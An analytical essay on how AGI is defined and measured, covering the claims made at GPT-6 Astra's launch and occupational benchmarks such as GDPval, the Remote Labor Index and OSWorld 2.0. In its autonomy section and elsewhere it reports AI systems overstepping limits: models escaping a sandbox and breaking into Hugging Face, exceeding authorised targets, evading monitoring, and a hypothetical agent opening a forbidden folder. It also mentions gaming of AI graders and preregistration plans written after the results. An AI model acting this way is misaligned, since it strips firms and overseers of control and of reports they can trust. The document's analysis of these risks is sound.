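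Fortune (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's list of stages doesn't include the term AGI, so it is unclear whether the company would claim AGI at the fourth stage, the fifth or some other point.

Morris and colleagues placed some earlier definitions on their own grid, including Legg's early definition of AGI at Competent and OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. The charter belongs that high only if "outperform humans" means outperforming nearly everyone who does the work. If it means outperforming the typical worker, the charter describes something close to Competent AGI, two levels lower.

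### Which definitions could settle an argument

People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often agree about what the systems can do. When researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early leading model, critics rarely disputed its abilities, only whether they counted as general intelligence. In June 2026 J. E. Aguilera Briones, a business researcher in Mexico, published *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which examines how well different kinds of definition could settle such a dispute.

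Aguilera Briones scored an example of each kind of definition on five criteria. A definition should come with a test whose result competent people would agree on. It should require ability in many fields and fix those fields in advance. It should state whether the system must act autonomously, though either answer is acceptable. It should specify whom or what to compare the system with. Its rule should also have a comparable meaning years later. Aguilera Briones gave no total score, because a total would hide where a definition is weak.

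The last column applies each kind of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. Aguilera Briones composed this claim from the public debate of 2023 to 2025.

| Kind of definition (example) | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Is the claim right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better than people at many tasks (no single author) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
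| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence on labour |
| Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, only "Emerging" |
| Human ability tests (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning efficiency (ARC Prize) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| No threshold at all | Low | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Refuses the question |

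The claim holds only under the loosest definition. Aguilera Briones traces its appeal to the phrase "well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase but require a system to match that adult on all ten abilities, including long-term memory. A listener may assume the system passed this harder test.

Someone who believes the claim could reply that the stricter definitions are too strict, and that a system which does most of what an educated adult is paid to do shouldn't need human-like memory. Aguilera Briones accepts that this argument is legitimate, but it concerns which definition to adopt, and the people who make it may have a stake in the answer. The paper therefore also records who wrote each definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

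The scores are weak evidence. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the claim and did all the scoring, and concedes that nobody has tested whether other people would give the same marks. Some people would probably mark differently. OpenAI's charter gets only "partial" on autonomy, on the grounds that it doesn't state its position, yet its definition begins with "highly autonomous". It also gets "partial" for its comparison group, although the only comparison given is "humans".

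### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

The verdicts in that table rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

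Brockman didn't define AGI. When reporters asked if OpenAI was formally declaring it, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a passage Siegler quotes from the news site The New Stack. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials didn't formally make the claim either. Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but he told reporters that it had come in pieces (Fortune, 2026).

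In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether AGI needs a model that keeps learning. Brockman answered that it matters whether the system can learn from its user and adapt, but that how it stores the memories is a detail. He was surprised how far models had got just by writing notes. A system that depends on its notes could meet Brockman's standard but score zero for long-term memory in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework.

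Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Huang therefore had a commercial interest in making the claim. It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* adds that shortly before this one he had treated the term as effectively meaningless.

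Brockman shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". If any of three successive models could mark its start, the announcement gives very little information about Astra.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions, as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) reports. Marcus and Miles Brundage chose ten tasks as criteria and would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus thinks Astra meets one or two of the criteria.

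*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and advisory firm Forrester, reaches the opposite verdict. Forrester complains that several of Marcus's ten criteria look more like criteria for superintelligence, and that he had earlier helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. This is a fair complaint about Marcus's consistency, but his switch to a harder test doesn't mean that Astra qualifies as AGI.

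### Astra under each framework

In its comparison of 10 September, the AGI Society concluded that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. For some of the older proposed tests, including Turing's, the only evidence it listed came from earlier GPT models.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' abilities. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. If the abilities of separate systems were counted together, a company could claim AGI for a set of models that were each good at different things, though none was general.

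Morris and colleagues' grid requires percentiles, but most of Astra's scores are success rates. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6% of tasks and took about 40 minutes on each. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Neither result shows how a median office worker would do on the test, so we can't tell from them whether Astra is Competent.

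OpenAI's charter has the same problem. Business Standard judges that Astra moves further towards the autonomy the charter requires than any earlier OpenAI model. A test of many kinds of paid work would be the natural evidence for breadth, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch did not include one of OpenAI's benchmarks of economic work.

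Legg's test is a search for failures that would take months, and nobody has published the result of one on Astra. The searchers would probably start by testing whether it can learn over long periods.

ARC Prize had the strongest result in Astra's favour but declined to call the system AGI. When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. Before Astra's release, Lukas Donkers, who helped make the benchmark's games, wrote in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving them doesn't show that a system is an AGI. But as long as no system can solve them, he argued, people can be confident that AGI hasn't arrived.

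By that logic, whether the test rules Astra out as AGI depends on which of its two scores counts. ARC Prize's view of AGI implies that it is the 62.7% with the Standard harness, which would still rule Astra out. If the 99.9% with the Provider Adapter counts instead, Astra has passed, and the test can't settle whether it is AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS that the benchmark measures only one part of AGI, and that because AGI is general, there will probably never be a single test for it.

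Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, both veterans of the field, had other reasons for not being persuaded. Goertzel told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data than the whole internet. ARC Prize's efficiency score doesn't address Bach's objection because it doesn't count the model's training data.

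### Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, applied a more practical definition of AGI to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. On his blog, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. This resembles Competent AGI limited to computer work, and Mollick says it excludes most actual jobs. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

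He tried Fable on very different projects before its launch. In one, he asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for this. Fable studied the keyboard's existing software to learn how the lights and the knob work, then wrote six games that worked on the first try.

He then told it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives which local park and water projects were getting money before the work went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments for the first issues, and estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%.

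Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan. But he stopped before any customers were involved, so the trial shows that Fable can plan a business and not that it can run one. He suspected he could make a real attempt at running the business with a few hours of human work a week. At three hours a week, that would be 156 hours a year, about 39 times the original limit of four.

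Another project was a website recreating a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable covered 35 major works, and Mollick, who checked the site himself and with other AI systems, found no major errors. He thought the work would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but very dull, and the second was a children's game. When he asked why a poem's rhythm mattered, Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about the poem. Fable noticed none of these problems itself, though it fixed each one in minutes once he complained.

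Finally, Mollick asked Fable for original research. It found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity didn't change to match, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick rated the paper above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students, and producing it took less than an hour of his time.

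The paper also ran to 182 pages, because Fable added an analysis for every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had told it to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before looking at the results, but it kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results. No person has fully checked the findings.

These trials are realistic, and Mollick knows entrepreneurship research well enough to judge some of them. But they are one person's impressions of tasks he chose, with no human experts doing the same work for comparison. The failures are probably more informative than the praise, since several have the same cause. Fable did a lot of skilled work but didn't recognise when the result was boring, too long or not what Mollick had asked for. An employee with that weakness needs a manager who reads everything, but Mollick says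 AI now produces research faster than anyone can read it.

### What the autonomy criterion adds

During the business project, Fable asked Mollick whether it could start sending public-records requests to local governments. Another system might have sent them without asking. Both would be equally capable of writing the requests, but a firm could give only Fable unsupervised access to its email account.

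In July 2026 some of OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond its target 48% of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

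How much a 0% rate shows depends on the number of attempts. If OpenAI ran the test 100 times, a model that breaks the rules 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never breaking them in the test. An office agent with that failure rate and ten difficult tasks a day would overstep about twice a week. Axios also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight, so a supervisor might be less likely to notice when it oversteps.

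Less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra had a perfect score, but the newer model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra would not lower its performance rating under Morris and colleagues' framework, because that rating measures what a system can do. It would rank lower on their autonomy scale, because a person would have to approve its actions. The distinction is useful, but the two scales overlap. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help as an ability a general system needs, so a model that can't tell when to ask is also less capable. A model that can tell but goes ahead anyway has a fault in its behaviour, which a test of ability might miss.

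Legg's bar raises the same question. Most adults can follow an instruction such as "don't open that folder". Suppose an agent at the paralegal's firm has to mark the relevant emails, finds some in a folder it has no permission to open, and gets in anyway to finish the job. If the folder holds the other side's confidential legal advice, the firm could have to withdraw from the case. For that work, the firm would be better off with a less capable system that stopped and asked.

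### Whether to have a threshold at all

Some critics would drop the threshold altogether. Aguilera Briones describes their strongest argument as one about values: people who disagree about AGI disagree about which abilities matter and what kind of future is worth building, and a better test can't settle that. Rebecca Johnson made a different objection, telling ACS that she doesn't believe Astra has achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Taken literally, though, her argument implies that nobody can tell whether it has, which would count equally against a confident "no".

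Another practical objection is that a milestone is useful if something changes when a system passes it, and nothing in the paralegal's office changed on 3 September. Her clients could still forbid the firm from uploading their documents, and somebody still had to check the citations. TechRadar similarly argues that an AI doctor has to diagnose an illness and suggest a treatment, but doesn't need to be good at everything.

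Aguirre accepts much of this but keeps the terms. He admits they are reductive and that there is no single "human level", but he thinks people need words for the points at which AI's effects on society change. The right definition also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones notes that a regulator who wants an early warning can tolerate false alarms, while the parties to a contract need a bar they can both check. Forecasters need one they can link to a measurable trend.

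These arguments support a set of levels better than a single threshold. Calling Astra "an AGI" leads to an argument about the word, but somebody can test the claim that Astra matches the median paralegal at marking emails but not at drafting witness statements. That claim stays useful even if nobody ever agrees on how many such tasks make an AGI. The firm could check the first half by giving Astra 500 old emails that its lawyers have already sorted, counting the ones it misses, and checking whether it opened anything outside the case folder.

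## Tests with real work products across occupations

A work-sample test asks for a real work product and grades it against a professional's. A firm runs a small one when it gives an AI system 500 old emails and counts its mistakes. Two research teams have built such tests to cover many kinds of work. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations, and the Remote Labor Index consists of whole freelance projects. Both test more directly than puzzles do whether a system can do most of the valuable work done on computers. In late 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index.

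### How OpenAI built GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the 44 occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To decide which occupations were digital, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with more weight given to important and frequent tasks. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

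Whether a job near the 60% line qualifies could depend on whether hours or tasks are counted. The paralegal spends 62.5% of her hours at the keyboard, but only four of her seven tasks, or 57%, are keyboard work. An occupation can also qualify even if the test can't examine two-fifths of its tasks. Wages decide which occupations are included, but each one counts equally, with 30 tasks in the full set of 1,320 and five in the "gold" set of 220 that OpenAI published.

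Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on work they had produced on the job. Each package has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's own finished product. A paralegal's package, for example, might contain a recorded call, a request for a witness statement in the court's format, and the finished statement. Half the gold tasks take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

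Graders from the same occupation then see the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and rank the work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three people grade each attempt. The graders could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Graders gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

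A "win" means the grader preferred the model's work, and a "tie" means the grader judged the two equally good. The headline score adds wins and ties, so a model equal to the professionals would score a little above 50%. For example, if two equally good lawyers competed and 10% of the comparisons were ties, each would win 45% and score 55%. A model that scores 48% is therefore slightly behind the professionals. The score doesn't measure what share of their jobs the model can do.

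### GDPval's results

At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. Graders particularly liked the look of its documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. For OpenAI's models, Patwardhan and colleagues give win rates of 12.5% for GPT-4o, 29.1% for o4-mini, 35.2% for o3 and 39.0% for GPT-5. They mention only wins when defining this rate, so it may not be strictly comparable with Claude's figure.

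Other professionals also rated how bad GPT-5's losing work was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% in the catastrophic group, which covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new grader thought the model's work was better than the professional's. Most of the rest was usable but weaker. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, then about 18 in every 100 of its products were unfit for use, including about two that were dangerous. Nobody rated the professionals' losing work in the same way, so it isn't clear how much worse than people this is.

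The newest figures come from different versions of the test, so they don't extend this series. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, adapted OpenAI's tasks into a ranking called GDPval-AA. It uses Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, and by the usual formula a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In June, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first with 1,890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5. In September, on version 2, it put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol's work would win about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early.

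OpenAI now has its own successor to GDPval, GDPval v2, with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points above its predecessor, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That could be a rise from 50% to 56% or from 85% to 91%, and only the second would put the model well ahead of the professionals.

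### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects projects that freelancers had already finished. Most came through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The final 240 projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, video, product design, games and data analysis. They represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

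Evaluators compare the AI system's product with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. It passes if two of three evaluators agree that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The grading is quicker than GDPval's. Evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average, so they could easily miss a mistake in 29 hours' worth of work. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would still agree about 94% of the time, because both would fail nearly everything. The team did audit every product that passed.

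| Date | System | Projects passed | Who reported it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Welingelichte Kringen |
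| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Welingelichte Kringen |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Welingelichte Kringen |

The July figures are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figures are from the official ranking of 10 November, as reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a week after that ranking.

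In a year, the best result rose from six projects to 99, partly because test conditions improved. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news article by 新智元, explains that the first published figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because American export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

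The 41.3% is also a big jump from the 17.9% of Claude Fable 5.1, released only two months earlier. By contrast, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text tasks, found that AI mostly improves gradually and across the board (a "rising tide"). The two findings are compatible, because a pass mark can turn a gradual improvement into a jump. If a model's work gets a little better everywhere and many projects were just short of acceptable, many will pass at once.

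Scoring by money earned instead of projects passed can also change the result. At launch, Manus passed 2.5% of the projects but earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because the projects it passed paid less than average.

### Why the same model can score 39% and 1.7%

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably differ most in the kind of work they test. GDPval's tasks come from occupations in fields such as finance, government and retail, and many end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, video, sound and 3D modelling. AI systems' early successes on it were mostly in audio, images, report writing and collecting data from websites. Welingelichte Kringen reports that projects whose many files have to fit together, such as a 3D model of a house, remain among the hardest. GPT-5's low score on the index is weak evidence of how well it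 would draft a letter for the paralegal.

Both tests supply the information needed for the job, but GDPval's requests give more guidance. They can explain where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, and a manager who writes instructions that detailed has already done part of the job. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing such guidance, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

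Projects in the Remote Labor Index are also bigger, but length alone doesn't explain the gap. On GDPval, models won less often as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as the time professionals had needed increased, and may have risen slightly. The systems failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art that takes people hours. Whether a project has several parts that must agree seems to matter more. One brief for a redesigned bathroom asked for a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic images, all of the same room.

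File problems also lowered AI scores on both tests. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, 17.6% of AI products had corrupted or unusable files and 35.7% were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes. On GDPval, over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues eliminated them by telling the model to convert its pages to images and look at them before submitting. Together with similar instructions, this raised its win rate by five percentage points.

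The pass mark explains less of the gap between the two tests than it might seem to. Both tests count a product that ties with the professional's as a success. GDPval is stricter in one respect, because it counts work that an employer could use as a loss if the professional's is better. If it counted usable work as a success, GPT-5 would score about 82%, and the gap would be even wider.

Neither test lets the system talk with the client, so this can't explain the gap either, but it affects how to interpret both scores. Fable 5.2 fixed the dull literature website within minutes after Mollick complained, and one round of comments might turn some failures on these tests into passes. On the other hand, the system never has to find out what a confused client wants, while a freelancer may need a call with the client to learn that the ring in the photograph is the old design.

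### Ten steps at 95%

Long jobs are hard partly because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the paralegal's firm asks an agent to prepare the documents for a hearing. The job takes ten steps, such as removing duplicate emails, putting the rest in date order, numbering the pages and matching each page to a paragraph of the witness statement. One wrong step spoils the result. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten go right is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

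| Success rate at each step | Ten steps | Twenty steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |

To finish a ten-step job 95% of the time, an agent has to get each step right 99.5% of the time. An improvement from 95% to 99.5% on a test of single steps might look small, but it would cut a firm's failures from four jobs in ten to one in twenty.

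An agent's mistakes can be related. If it misunderstands the request, it may get every step of that job wrong and then make no mistakes on the next. Suppose each job has ten steps and the agent gets 95% of steps right. The share of jobs that succeed can be anywhere from 50%, if no job has more than one mistake, to 95%, if every failed job has all ten steps wrong. Testers have to run whole jobs to measure it.

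The calculation also assumes that the agent can't correct its mistakes. If something checks each step and the agent redoes the ones it got wrong, its odds of success improve, depending on how good the check is and whether a second attempt goes better. The table allows one retry and assumes the check never flags a correct step.

| Checking after each step | Each step | All ten steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
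| None | 95% | 60% |
| Catches 80% of mistakes, and 95% of retries succeed | 98.8% | 89% |
| Catches 80% of mistakes, and half of retries succeed | 97% | 74% |
| Catches 20% of mistakes, and 95% of retries succeed | 96% | 66% |

An AI checker helps least when it has the same weaknesses as the system it checks. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from people, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, compared with 8.3% from people. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, and only someone who opened the accompanying 3D file would see that the model of the room was malformed. Judges that can't operate the software reliably will miss this. However, the Center for AI Safety found that the critic agent improved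 the work, so an imperfect checker is still useful as long as nobody treats its approval as final.

### What a person's checking costs

People check better than the automated judge but take longer. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens if a professional has a model try a task, reviews the result, and does the task herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

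where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs alone. On the gold tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With a win rate of 39%, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The model works 90 times as fast, but the professional finishes only 1.12 times as fast.

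Given these times, a model speeds up the work only if its win rate is above about 28%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work slower. Even a model that won every time would leave 113.5 minutes of waiting and reviewing, so the work would go at most about 3.6 times as fast.

If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R) ÷ w, which for GPT-5 is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone. This assumes that the model has the same chance of success at every attempt. If it always fails at some tasks, she could review attempt after attempt and never get a usable result. Patwardhan and colleagues think the formula underestimates how much the model helps, since a professional would improve her instructions after a bad attempt and get quicker at reviewing. But they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in a law firm could exceed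 the value of all the time saved.

### Which levels the scores speak to

GDPval is the better match for Google DeepMind's Competent AGI, because it compares a system with people who have the relevant skill. If each professional is typical of the occupation, a system's win rate is roughly its average percentile. But Competent AGI requires the 50th percentile on most tasks, which an average may not show. A system that always won on half the tasks and lost on the rest would score the same as one that matched the professionals on every task. Results at launch varied a lot between occupations, and the strongest models nearly matched the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade.

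GDPval was OpenAI's attempt to test something like the "most economically valuable work" of its charter, but it leaves out manual work, private software, communication with other people and work that depends on unwritten knowledge of the workplace. It also gives very little evidence on autonomy, because a person supplies detailed instructions for each task. The Remote Labor Index is more relevant to autonomy, since the system has to complete a whole project alone. Fable 5.2's 41.3% falls short of even the loosest reading of "most", which is more than half of the projects.

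Neither test can confirm or rule out Legg's minimal AGI. A typical adult can't design a ring in 3D software, so a system can fail that project and still do everything people typically do. Probably no single freelancer could pass 99 projects in 23 kinds of work. A second freelancer who redid the projects in her own field would presumably fail some of them, and without knowing what share, it's hard to say how far 41.3% is from human performance.

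*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, concludes that progress on these tests should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can take over whole digital professions. Mazeika and colleagues agree that a system that scored 100% on their index might still do worse than people at the work they excluded, such as tutoring and managing a project team.

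### Who builds the tests

OpenAI sells some of the models tested on GDPval. It also picked the occupations, recruited the professionals and chose the settings for each model, and any of these choices could have favoured its own products. The launch results are somewhat reassuring because OpenAI reported that a competitor's model came first. Anyone can rerun the 220 published tasks, but developers can also train on them. GDPval v2 is internal, so outsiders cannot verify the 6.2-point figure.

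Developers also choose which results to advertise. OpenAI left one of its benchmarks of economic work out of the GPT-6 Astra launch, and days later Artificial Analysis found that the model had slipped on the firm's own version of GDPval. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's charts for the next version as somewhat selected, and thinks the model is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly. If so, its scores on machine-graded tests could be too high for the same reason that the Remote Labor Index's automated judge was too generous.

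Independent test builders have their own priorities. The Center for AI Safety warns about the dangers of AI, so rapid progress supports its message, but it has kept human graders even though a cheaper automated judge would have produced far higher scores. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing fields by their share of GDP, arguing that much ordinary work doesn't justify the price of the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and law, and deliberately omits government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but a high score would be weak evidence that a system could do most office work.

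Employers can avoid some of these problems by testing systems on their own work. Epoch AI did this in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a single research organisation, and a firm with more routine work might well get a different result.

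## Tests in administration, finance and data analysis

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index average over dozens of kinds of work, so neither shows whether a system could do a particular job. Tests within a single field give a better indication. In administration, finance and data analysis, the best published scores range from under 20% to over 80%, partly because the tasks differ in difficulty and partly because testers define success differently.

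### Administration and OSWorld 2.0

Administrators operate ordinary software, arrange meetings, fill in forms, keep records, answer email and deal with customers' requests. The most demanding public test of this kind of work is OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators released in June 2026. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that an agent must carry out on a real desktop, using everyday programs and 31 imitation websites for services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld.

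In one task, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds the right amounts in a pile of receipts, matches them to bank charges and copies the employee's details from an earlier claim. While it works, an email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user, played by another model, can clear up, so the agent has to stop and ask.

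The tasks are realistic, but they aren't a sample of what administrators do. A small team of trained annotators wrote about 90% of them, often after learning the software from tutorials. Research, education and creative production account for over 40% of the tasks. Two people completed each task to check that it was possible.

### Why 20.6% and 72.6% don't compare

OSWorld 2.0 checks the final state of the computer against a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average, and reports two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks on which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. If an agent filing a claim gets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints right but enters the wrong account code, it scores 96% in partial credit and zero for completion, and an accounts department would probably send the claim back.

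At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 20.6% full completion and a partial score of 54.8%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September launch announcement, reports a partial score of 72.6%, which is comparable to the 54.8%, not the 20.6%.

| | Claude Opus 4.8, June | GPT-6 Astra, September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full completion | 20.6% | Not published |
| Partial score | 54.8% | 72.6% |
| Tasks | All 108, June release | Only those that work offline, August release |
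| Who ran the test | Its authors | OpenAI |

Even the two partial scores are only roughly comparable. Steel.dev, which tracks results on agent benchmarks, warns that the August release changed both the tasks and the grading.

Claude Opus 5, at its second-highest effort setting, had a partial score of 73.1% and finished 33.3% of the tasks. Sai, an agent from Simular, had a partial score of 73.0% and finished 28.3%. If Astra is similar, it finishes about three tasks in ten.

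Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, helped build the *OSWorld 2.0* test and has a leaderboard for it. The best result there is 44.3% full completion, by Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort. The leaderboard also lists the same model at the same effort setting with 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference. Employers should therefore treat a lead of a few points as noise.

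Opus 4.8's mistakes were concentrated in particular tasks. It finished one task in five, but if it had passed each checkpoint independently with a 54.8% chance, it would have completed a 27-checkpoint task about once in 11 million attempts. On the tasks it didn't finish, it earned about 43% of the credit.

Opus 4.8 cost about $72 a task, or roughly $350 for each task it finished. Simular reports $15.70 a task for Sai, or about $56 per finished task, though Simular sells Sai and is another of the test's co-authors. An office worker paid $30 an hour would cost $48 for the median task. The agents' figures leave out the cost of checking which tasks they finished.

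### Office tasks that agents get right and wrong

Agents tend to fail because they lose track of instructions, overlook messages that arrive partway through a task, guess when they should ask, or submit work without checking it. They rarely fail because they can't click the right button. Every model that XLANG Lab analysed spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

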